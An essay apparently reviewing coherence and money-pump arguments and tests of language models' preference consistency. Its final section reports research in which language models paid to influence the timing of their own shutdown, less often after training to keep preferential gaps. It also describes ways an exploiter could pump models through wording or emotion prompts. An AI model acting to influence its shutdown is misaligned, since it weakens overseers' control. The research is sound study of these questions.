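Grace expects a reformed agent to resemble the original but with less internal conflict. Suppose an agent has no settled view on whether to trade a red ball for any number of blue balls between ten and fifteen. It might buy a red ball for fifteen and sell it for ten, losing five blue balls. She thinks such an agent is much more likely to settle on a price of about twelve than to develop a strange new desire that makes its old behaviour coherent. She also expects it to pursue its goals more effectively afterwards. A company that rotates between three chief executives with different priorities wastes effort introducing and cancelling policies, even if none of them tries to thwart the others.

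She does not claim that this force is strong. Humans still choose inconsistently between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years, so it has evidently not been strong enough to make them coherent. But she warns against applying this directly to AI. Computers have quickly achieved things that took evolution and human culture far longer, and she notes that how hard it is for an agent to reform depends on the machinery available.

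The AI Impacts page on coherence arguments, written mainly by Grace, lists conditions that must hold before a possible loss leads an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the flaw in its preferences, which may be hard if the flaw lies in the relationship between many of them. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough for the agent to make fixing the flaw a priority. The agent must also be able to change its own preferences.

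Finally, the loss must motivate the agent to become coherent. The agent could instead conclude that losing money this way is good, because every trade in the series was good. Only its makers or its competitors could then push it toward coherence.

### Why an agent might keep its flaws

Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines an argument with three premises: an exploitability argument supports each axiom of expected utility theory, advanced AI will avoid exploitation, and we could make useful predictions if we knew that an AI behaved as if it maximised expected utility. He rejects all three. The first fails because there is no known sure-loss argument for the continuity axiom. His case against the second is mainly about benefits and drawbacks.

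He accepts that developers will put a great deal of effort into making AI systems more capable, that people will keep and build on the most successful ones, and that AI will help with the work. He thinks this will probably make the systems less exploitable, but he doubts that it will make them completely unexploitable.

He begins with institutions that have survived strong competition despite exploitable preferences. A company's board might have three members, Alice, Bob and Carol, who decide by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's preferences then form a cycle, even if each member's are transitive. A democracy's preferences can cycle in a similar way when one government prefers X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X.

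Bales infers that these cycles either cause small losses in practice or come from procedures whose benefits outweigh the losses. He presents this as suggestive rather than decisive. Companies and countries also find it hard to replace their procedures, so the survival of those procedures is weaker evidence about a program that somebody could correct quickly.

He also questions whether more intelligent agents are more coherent. Psychologists have found that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. One possible explanation is that an agent that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. Ten options contain 120 groups of three in which preferences could form a cycle, and a hundred options contain 161,700. Harris, summarizing the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, describes this as a possible trade-off between handling complex information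 and avoiding exploitation. Researchers can look for this trade-off by comparing AI models of different sizes.

#### What coherence gains

Hypothetical exploitation costs an agent nothing. If an AI has a preference cycle involving a rare mineral, for example, only somebody with access to the mineral can exploit the cycle. An agent might also lose money without an exploiter, if ordinary events happen to lead it round a cycle. Bales thinks this justifies removing only the flaws likely to matter in the normal course of events.

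Coherence also doesn't protect an agent against most of the ways people take advantage of each other. Fraudsters use false information, investors profit from knowing more than others about the stock market, and countries threaten each other with force. All of these can work against an agent that maximises expected utility. An exploiter who can no longer run a money pump may switch to another method. If he could recover half of the £30 in the earlier example by lying about what he was selling, removing the cycle would save the agent only £15.

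#### What coherence costs

Effort spent making an AI coherent could go into other improvements instead. If the AI loses money because it understands the stock market less well than other traders, teaching it more about finance may save more money than removing a cycle from its preferences. Bales notes that this trade-off might disappear if developers had enough resources to make every useful improvement, but he doubts that they will have enough.

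Maximising expected utility also takes computing power. To do it exactly, an agent has to take account of every relevant state of the world, and the number of possible states doubles with each yes-or-no fact. Twenty such facts can combine in about a million ways, and forty in about a trillion. An agent that only behaves as if it had done the calculation must still have solved the same problem somehow. Bales doesn't think this rules out coherence, because an agent can use a coarser description of the world or an approximate method. But a coarser description leaves out details that may matter, and even a close approximation takes computing power.

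The third disadvantage he describes arises when an AI designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor without cyclic preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A, which the original AI considers a change for the worse.

The agent in the running example prefers C to A by 1p, B to C by 2p and A to B by 3p. A coherent successor that keeps the last two preferences must value A at 5p more than C. It will therefore pay nearly 5p to swap C for A, which the original agent values at 1p less than C. By the original agent's standards, this one trade loses nearly 6p, as much as a lap of the cycle.

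The agent could limit the damage by changing each of the three preferences by 2p. The successor would then value A at 1p more than B or C and be indifferent between B and C. No trade it made or refused would cost more than 2p by the original agent's standards. But three 2p mistakes in ordinary trading would cancel the benefit of avoiding one lap of the pump. Bales notes that his argument assumes the AI cares about what happens regardless of which agent brings it about.

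He concludes that the disadvantages of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. But he accepts that AI systems may approximate unexploitable agents, particularly in situations they are likely to encounter, and above all where exploitation is a serious risk. He leaves open whether AIs might exploit each other more easily than humans do, for example if one could read another's code. Such access would make flaws easier to find and strengthen the pressure to remove them.

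This weaker claim fits the cost comparison. An AI that buys and sells electricity all day would have good reason to remove a cycle from its preferences between electricity contracts. But it could keep a much larger cycle in its preferences between paintings indefinitely, because nobody ever offers it a painting.

### Other ways to stop the loss

Even if a loss is large enough to change an agent, the agent may not become more coherent. It could bring its preferences closer to the axioms by removing the cycle or, if a preferential gap makes it exploitable, by filling the gap. But it could also keep the same preferences and remember its past trades, or avoid the trader who exploits it.

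Suppose the agent in the running example is myopic and expects to go round its cycle a thousand times. It will lose just under £60. If it follows a rule of remembering what it has held and never paying to get it back, it will lose just under 3p in total, assuming it starts with A. The rule is well worth adopting if it costs £1 to set up. Removing the cycle could then save at most another 3p, so there is almost no pressure left to remove it. An agent with preferential gaps can do better with Thornley's policy, which prevents sure losses without filling the gaps in advance.

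Using memory to avoid losses can cost more than the losses themselves. If checking its records costs the agent a hundredth of a penny per trade, a million trades will cost it £100. An agent that would lose only £30 over those trades should accept the losses rather than check, unless it can remove the flaw permanently for £20. Avoiding a trader may also mean missing some good bargains. The agent's best response depends on how often it trades and which change is cheapest to make.

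The same applies when somebody else changes the agent. A training process that penalises an AI for losing money would reward any behaviour that stopped the loss, including remembering past trades and refusing suspicious offers. After training, the AI might no longer lose money but still have cyclic preferences.

### What an observer could predict

Yudkowsky's argument on Arbital concerns what humans could predict about a very capable agent. He imagines an agent that spends $150 on taxis from Berkeley to San Francisco, on to San Jose and back to Berkeley. The agent or its programmers could see that this is a waste and try to prevent it without knowing any theorems about rationality.

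Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence would take too much computation. For instance, an agent might give a mathematical theorem a low probability when asked about it alone, but a higher probability when asked about the theorem together with an intermediate result that helps it see how a proof could go. That is incoherent, since the pair cannot be more likely than the theorem alone. But he argues that if humans can work out in advance that a flaw exists, a more capable agent can too, and that a flaw significant enough for humans to care about will also be damaging enough to be worth removing.

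Yudkowsky identifies a possible loophole, which is that some predictable flaws might do the agent no harm. Comparing the harm a flaw does with the effort of repairing it suggests a wider loophole, because the agent may also keep harmful flaws that aren't worth repairing. An observer could discover a preference cycle by asking three questions, even if the agent would lose only a few pence from it in its lifetime. Yudkowsky allows for this to some extent, since he expects agents to eliminate wasteful behaviour only where a reasonable amount of computation is enough to do so. He also warns that a safe method of developing AI should not depend on advanced agents being coherent.

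A commenter on the forum post *[Linkpost] Will AI avoid exploitation?* similarly argues that somebody who cannot find any way to exploit an AI might do best to treat it as maximising utility. The commenter compares this person to a poor chess player, who may have no better way to predict an above-average player than to expect good moves, even though the stronger player makes mistakes. But the poor player knows that the aim of chess is checkmate, and the commenter acknowledges that we need to know what an AI is trying to achieve before we can say that nobody is exploiting it.

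The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah bases a more general objection on this problem. Any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace illustrates his point with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not money-pumped the traveller, because they wanted to visit Paris and come back. Even a creature that only twitches on the ground could be maximising a utility function that values exactly those twitches most. So knowing only that an agent is coherent does not rule out any behaviour.

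Bales rejects the third premise of the argument for the same reason. An agent that pays a penny for each swap, from an apple to a banana to a carrot and back to an apple, may want each of them at a different moment. To make predictions, we have to assume something about what the agent values. Bales suggests we could learn this from how developers train it, or assume that its utility function is fairly simple.

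Grace agrees that coherence is logically compatible with any behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely. She compares two couples in parked cars. The first is enjoying a quiet conversation, while the second is stuck because the partners disagree about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument. An agent with conflicting preferences is like the second couple, and it has a reason to change even if an outsider could invent a utility function that explains everything it has done so far.

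Shah and Grace can both be right, because he asks what follows from coherence alone and she asks what will happen to an agent that already wants things such as money. The cost comparison requires an agent like Grace's, since we cannot add up an agent's losses without knowing what it counts as a loss.

An agent's owners may also want to change it for reasons unrelated to its coherence. Grace imagines an AI that values red balls more highly on Tuesdays. Its preferences are consistent, so it has no reason of its own to change them. But if its owner has refused to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the owner will want to correct it. Such corrections move the AI's preferences toward its owner's, which makes the AI more coherent only if the owner's preferences are more coherent than its own.

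### Incoherent choices that earn more

A flaw may also survive because it is a side effect of something useful, not only because removing it takes too many resources. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, a study of decision biases, points out that natural selection does not operate on principles of coherence, and that choices that look irrational may still help an animal survive and reproduce.

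Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, propose how this could happen in people. They suggest that we compare two options one attribute at a time, adding up the scores as we go. On each attribute, we give less weight to the lower score. They call this selective integration.

The table gives an example with three job candidates who each score 6 points in total.

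| | Intelligence | Motivation | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the lower score on each attribute counts for only half. Against B, A wins on intelligence and motivation and gets 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5 points. B wins only on experience and gets 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5. By the same calculation, B beats C and C beats A, each by 5.5 to 4.5. This creates a preference cycle among equally good candidates.

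The same rule can improve other choices. Suppose candidate D scores 3, 3 and 2, and candidate E scores 2, 2 and 3. D is better by 8 points to 7. Halving the lower score in each pair changes the totals to 7 and 5, which increases D's lead from 1 point to 2. Now suppose that the brain adds random noise as it totals the scores, and that the resulting change in D's lead follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. We would choose D about 69% of the time with a lead of 1 point, and about 84% of the time with a lead of 2.

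Selective integration sometimes favours the wrong candidate, because a person who is slightly better on two attributes can beat one who is much better on the third. In simulations, Tsetsos and colleagues found that giving both options full weight was best when the scores were added up without noise. When adding them up was noisy, some selective integration made choices more accurate, and the ideal amount increased with the noise. But noise in the original scores made it better to weight the options more equally.

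They then tested people on a similar task. In the first experiment, 28 people watched nine pairs of bars appear in quick succession and said which side had the taller bars on average. When the averages were equal, people chose the side that had won more of the individual pairs between 61% and 63% of the time. The effect remained when the bars appeared more slowly, so lack of time alone didn't explain it. Across four experiments with 93 people, those whose choices suggested more noise at the adding-up stage also relied more on selective integration.

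The evidence that people's preferences are really cyclic is weaker. In the fourth experiment, 11 of 21 people chose A over B, B over C and C over A significantly more than half the time. But a person could do this without having cyclic preferences, by switching between several transitive rankings. For example, someone who ranked the options like Alice on a third of days, like Bob on another third and like Carol on the rest would choose in the direction of the cycle two thirds of the time.

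A stricter test therefore counts people as intransitive only if they choose in the direction of the cycle more than two thirds of the time on average. Only three of the 21 met that standard. Tsetsos and colleagues argue that this test is too conservative and misses real cycles when choices are noisy. A reply, *Recasting a biologically motivated computational model*, connects their model to both tests and shows how to interpret the model within a random utility framework, in which the values a person attaches to options vary from one occasion to the next.

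Whether or not these people had cyclic preferences, the model shows how an agent could do better by choosing intransitively. In the job example, selective integration raises the chance of choosing D from 69% to 84%, and D is worth 1 point more than E, so the agent gains about 15 points over a hundred such choices. An exploiter who charged the full apparent difference of 1 point for each swap between A, B and C could take 3 points per lap. The agent would do better to give both options full weight only if the exploiter completed more than five laps for every hundred ordinary choices.

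Selective integration helps only if the agent has no better way to deal with the noise. If the agent doubled every score before adding them up, D's lead would also rise to 2 points, and there would be no cycle. Tsetsos and colleagues acknowledge that strengthening both inputs equally could work better than selective integration, but assume that the brain's limited energy and computing capacity prevent it.

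## What tests of AI systems show

Most tests of coherence in AI systems use large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Researchers ask a model to choose between options or estimate probabilities, and check whether its answers are consistent with one another. More capable models often do better on these tests. That could be because inconsistency hurt performance and training removed it, or because more capable models are better at comparing things.

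### Cycles in small and large models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two possible events they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 events included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid causing global devastation. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the two events, so the result for each pair is the share of answers favouring each event.

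In one test, researchers picked events at random in threes and calculated how likely a model's choices were to form a cycle. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of three answers are cycles. For the largest models the figure was below 1%. It fell steeply as the models' scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

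A rate below 1% could still mean many cycles, because 500 events form about 20.7 million groups of three, and 1% of those is about 200,000. Many of the groups are also easy to rank, since an AI system needs little coherence to prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike. The study did not measure how much a system would lose in any cycle. Mazeika and colleagues fit a statistical model in which the value of each event varies randomly from one answer to the next. If this model is right, most of the cycles involve events that the system values about equally, and an exploiter could charge very little for each swap.

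The models had nothing to lose in this test, and the number of cycles fell as exam scores rose, so the result looks like a by-product of general capability. Bales discusses the suggestion that more intelligent agents might be less coherent because they notice more distinctions. On the 500 events in this test, the more capable models were more coherent, but every model faced the same events, so a model that notices more distinctions had no extra ones to keep consistent. All 23 models date from 2024 or earlier.

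### Indifference or a gap

Because the models had to answer "A" or "B", they could not say that they had no preference. Mazeika and colleagues found that even the best models sometimes chose the same letter when the two options were swapped. OpenAI's GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000.

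They interpret "always pick A" as expressing indifference. As evidence, they show that a utility function predicts a model's other choices much better if they average over the two orders, which turns these cases into a 50–50 split. But an even split could just as naturally represent a preferential gap. Small changes to the sum would distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, but the only sum the example includes between $1,000 and $10,000 is $3,000.

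Suppose GPT-4o picked whichever option was listed first at every price between $1,000 and $10,000. An exploiter could sell it a car for just under $10,000 and buy the car back for just over $1,000, each time listing first the option he wanted the model to pick. The model would lose nearly $9,000 per round trip. If the order of the options decided its answer only between $2,990 and $3,010, it could lose at most $20 per round trip.

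*Incoherent Values*, a preprint that responds to this line of work, describes a test that uses small changes of this kind. The test looks for cycles in which a model prefers an improved option, A-plus, to A, and A to B, but B to A-plus. The preprint concludes that language models are still some way from fully coherent. A model could do well on the first test and badly on this one, because random groups of three from a varied list would rarely include both an option and a slightly better version of it.

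Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether wording mattered by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typos, rephrasing them and changing the option labels. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the estimated values of the events stayed closely correlated across these changes. However, rewording could still reverse the choice between two events of similar value without much affecting the correlation across the whole list, and an exploiter needs only a few such reversals.

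*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates models' preferences between investments from either their choices or their internal scores for each option on a menu. It finds a clear difference between being coherent about the economic content of a choice and being unaffected by features that should be irrelevant, which an exploiter who writes the menu controls.

### Models that reason before they answer

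Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on all four axioms of expected utility theory. To test completeness, they asked each question twice, with the options in a different order, and let the model answer "Indifferent". They counted a model as violating completeness if its choice depended on the order, whereas Mazeika and colleagues count the same behaviour as indifference.

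The transitivity test covered every pair in a group of three options. One group consisted of telling a lie that saves a life, telling the truth and causing a death, and staying silent with the same result. In the continuity test, the model chose between $20 for certain and a gamble on $30 or $10, while the chance of winning $30 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. The model passed if it switched options only once. The independence test checked whether mixing the same third gamble into both options changed the model's choice.

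Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately, in every model family and at every size. A separate test had models choose between a gamble and a sure sum. Without reasoning, their choices often depended little on whether the gamble was worth more on average. With reasoning switched on, their choices changed sharply at about the point where the gamble's average value equaled the sure sum.

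Turning on reasoning does not retrain a model, so no loss can have changed its preferences in between. The improvement comes from spending more computation on each answer. For the continuity and independence axioms, it may also have little to do with preferences, because the prompt told the model to maximise its monetary gain, and a program that could only calculate averages would pass both tests. The continuity test also used prizes of $10 to $30, so it could not detect an agent that refuses even the smallest risk of something terrible.

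Tak and colleagues also found that most of the models almost always preferred a bet on an urn with equal numbers of winning and losing balls to a bet on an urn whose contents were unknown. This result does not show that Elga and Gustafsson's money pump, which works on agents that dislike unknown chances, would work on these models. In the prompts that Tak and colleagues print, only red balls win, so a model might expect the unknown urn to contain fewer red balls. The two bets also offered the same prize, so a model might avoid unknown chances only when it considers the bets otherwise equal.

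### Budgets

Earlier research applied GARP, the test for cycles in a record of purchases, to language models. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 budgets to spend in decisions about risk, payments at different times, sharing with others, and food. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) later gave the risk and sharing tasks to four models. In each of the 25 rounds of its risk task, the model divides 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates, then receives the money from one account chosen at random. The rates vary from round to round.

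GPT-3.5 scored higher than human subjects on the same tasks. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that its average score on Afriat's efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, so on a $100 budget a 30-cent margin of error was typically enough to remove every violation. But the score was sensitive to how Chen and colleagues worded the choices. Andrews adds that each task involved only two goods and fairly few budgets. He suggests that more goods would make the test more demanding, and it is much easier to ask a language model thousands of questions than to ask a person.

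Later results vary more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that they depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice. According to Andrews, a 2025 paper by Wen found that telling a model to act as a particular kind of expert, such as an economist, made its choices satisfy GARP much less often. The survey also notes that revealed preference theory assumes that one agent makes all the choices. A model that plays an economist in one prompt and a biotechnology expert in the next is more like Rabinowicz's married couple than a single agent.

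These scores describe how consistent particular models are. They do not show whether losses or general capability made them so.

### Turning forecasts into a guaranteed profit

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures in dollars how inconsistent a model's beliefs are. It treats the model's forecasts as the opening prices of an automatic dealer, which adjusts each price as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q gains ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it does not, where a negative figure is a loss.

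Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that an event will happen and a 60% chance that it will not. A trader who treats these probabilities as prices moves them to the consistent values that make his profit the same whether or not the event happens.

| Trade | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Move "it will happen" from 50% to 44.95% | −10.65 cents | +9.62 cents |
| Move "it will not happen" from 60% to 55.05% | +11.66 cents | −8.61 cents |
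| Total | +1.01 cents | +1.01 cents |

An exploiter who could buy or sell $1 bets at the model's original prices would make 10 cents. The dealer loses much less because its prices move against the trader, so small inconsistencies cost it very little. If the two forecasts had been 50% and 51%, the guaranteed profit would have been about a hundredth of a cent. Making the inconsistency ten times smaller makes the profit about a hundred times smaller.

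The measure penalizes the same error more when forecasts are near 0% or 100%. A model that gave 89% to an event and 1% to its opposite would also be off by ten percentage points, but the trader could make almost 6 cents.

Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks of this kind to several language models. For most models, each check used 500 sets of related questions. The questions came from prediction websites and news articles. A model failed on a set if the trader could make at least 1 cent. The table gives four of the results for o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024.

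| Check | Failures, website questions | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 56% | 53% |
| An event is no more likely than something it implies | 27% | 18% |
| The chance of P, times the chance of Q given P, equals the chance of both | 41% | 66% |

The average profit over all ten checks was about 6 cents per set. On the first check, the average for the website questions was 7 cents. A trader would make the same profit from a model that gave an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 75% chance.

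### Consistency and accuracy

Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured inaccuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. Across models, the correlation between the Brier score and the trader's average profit was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. For the check on conditional probabilities, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.71. But for the check on opposites, they were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that did better on that check were, if anything, less accurate.

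The researchers tested only a few models, and they attribute part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy to better models being better at both. A model's error rate on MMLU, an exam in other subjects, also predicted its Brier score, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Overall consistency was therefore only a slightly better guide to accuracy than MMLU.

Researchers also tested whether making a model more consistent would make it more accurate. They took forecasts from GPT-4o-mini, asked it related questions, and replaced each original forecast with the one the trader would have moved it to. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but it did not reliably help on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate.

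The example above suggests one reason. The trader's profit is a guaranteed improvement in the combined logarithmic score of both forecasts, but not in the score of either one alone. Moving the first from 50% to 44.95% makes it worse if the event happens. The corrected forecaster gives only one forecast from each set, so the guarantee does not cover the forecast it gives.

Training a model for accuracy seems to make its forecasts more consistent too. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions and found that a trader could then make less money from its forecasts, although nothing in the training aimed at consistency. Of these results, this one comes closest to showing an agent becoming consistent under pressure from losses. An inconsistent set of forecasts is certain to score worse in total than some consistent set, so training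 that penalises bad scores also penalises inconsistency. However, the penalty is for inaccurate forecasts, and it applies even if nobody exploits the model.

Andrews proposes that developers calculate the largest sure loss that a model's probabilities allow, for a fixed total stake, and penalise the model for it during training. The developer would not need to know which events happened or what the model ought to believe. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained in this kind of way may learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. A model that answered 50% to every question would pass the checks on opposites and rewording.

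### Trading with a model

In all these experiments, researchers use the systems' answers to work out what an exploiter could take. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025), for instance, gives the money pump as one reason to test AI systems for transitivity. There seems to be no published experiment like Berg and colleagues' experiment on people, in which someone repeatedly trades with a language model that has a budget to protect and records how much the model loses before it stops trading. Chadwick and colleagues (2025) may come closest. Andrews says that they constructed money pumps and Dutch books against language models and found the models "directly exploitable", but his summary gives no amounts.

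Tak and colleagues found an inconsistency that would allow a very simple money pump. They asked models for the most they would pay for an everyday object, such as a mug, and the least they would accept to sell it. People usually ask more to sell than they would pay to buy, as Loomes and colleagues found with bets, but every model tested had a lower average selling price than average buying price. If a model would pay $10 for a mug and sell it for $8, an exploiter could make $2 by selling the model a mug and buying it back, without any other goods.

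An exploiter who can write part of the prompt could also exploit a model by changing the emotion it is told to act out. Qwen3 almost never gambled when prompted to act afraid. It gambled more when prompted to act angry, even if the gamble was worth less on average than the sure sum. The exploiter could sell it a gamble while it acts angry and buy the gamble back cheaply while it acts afraid.

These pumps might fail in a real conversation, where the model could see its earlier trades. The researchers generally put each question to the model separately, so the model that named a selling price for the mug had no record of having just paid more for it. With that record, a model might notice the loss, as the student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview did, or refuse to buy back what it had sold, but the tests do not measure how often this would happen.

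In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) let language models trade with each other in a type of experimental market where people often produce bubbles and crashes. The models mostly priced the asset near its true value. But traders could calculate that value from the market's rules, so the experiment tests whether a model can do the calculation and consistently trade on the result. A model could do this and still have cyclic preferences between things without a calculable value.

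### Training agents to keep their gaps

Thornley's proposal for AI systems that do not resist shutdown requires them to have preferential gaps. A system should prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long before shutdown. It should therefore have no preference between a short run and a long one, even if the long one contains more of what it wants.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to behave like this in gridworlds, which are small mazes made of squares. An agent goes through a series of short episodes, chooses how long each one lasts, and gets less reward if it keeps choosing the same length. It can't tell which episode it is in, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can in that time.

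They score agents on two measures. Usefulness is how well the agent does given the length it has chosen. Neutrality is how evenly it spreads its choices over the possible lengths. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives the formula, in which Pr(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l)

With two run lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1 for neutrality. An agent that chooses the longer run 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses it scores 0. The trained agents learned to be both useful and neutral.

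*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to more complex agents and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The gridworld agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents with a more conventional reward, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers also tested the language models in a new situation where they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

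| Result in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

One payment to change the time of shutdown is not a sure loss, just as the £9.99 paid to swap the violin for the painting was not. It would become one if the agent also paid to change the time back. After training, the models still had a substantial chance of paying, so somebody who kept making offers might collect from them. The training made this less likely but did not remove the gaps.

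The agents acquired gaps in their preferences because the designers chose a reward that favours such gaps, not because of exploitation or general capability. This coherence result shows that training can move an agent away from complete preferences as well as towards them.

These before-and-after figures do not show whether the gaps would survive further training. Pressure to remove them would probably come from rewarding the total number of coins collected, which usefulness does not measure. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and three in a long one. If it chooses between them at random with equal probability, it averages two coins per run but still gets the maximum usefulness score, because it collects every coin available in each. An agent that always chose the long run would average three. Further training that rewarded total coins would therefore penalise the gap by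 an average of one coin per run, even if nobody ever tried to exploit the agent.
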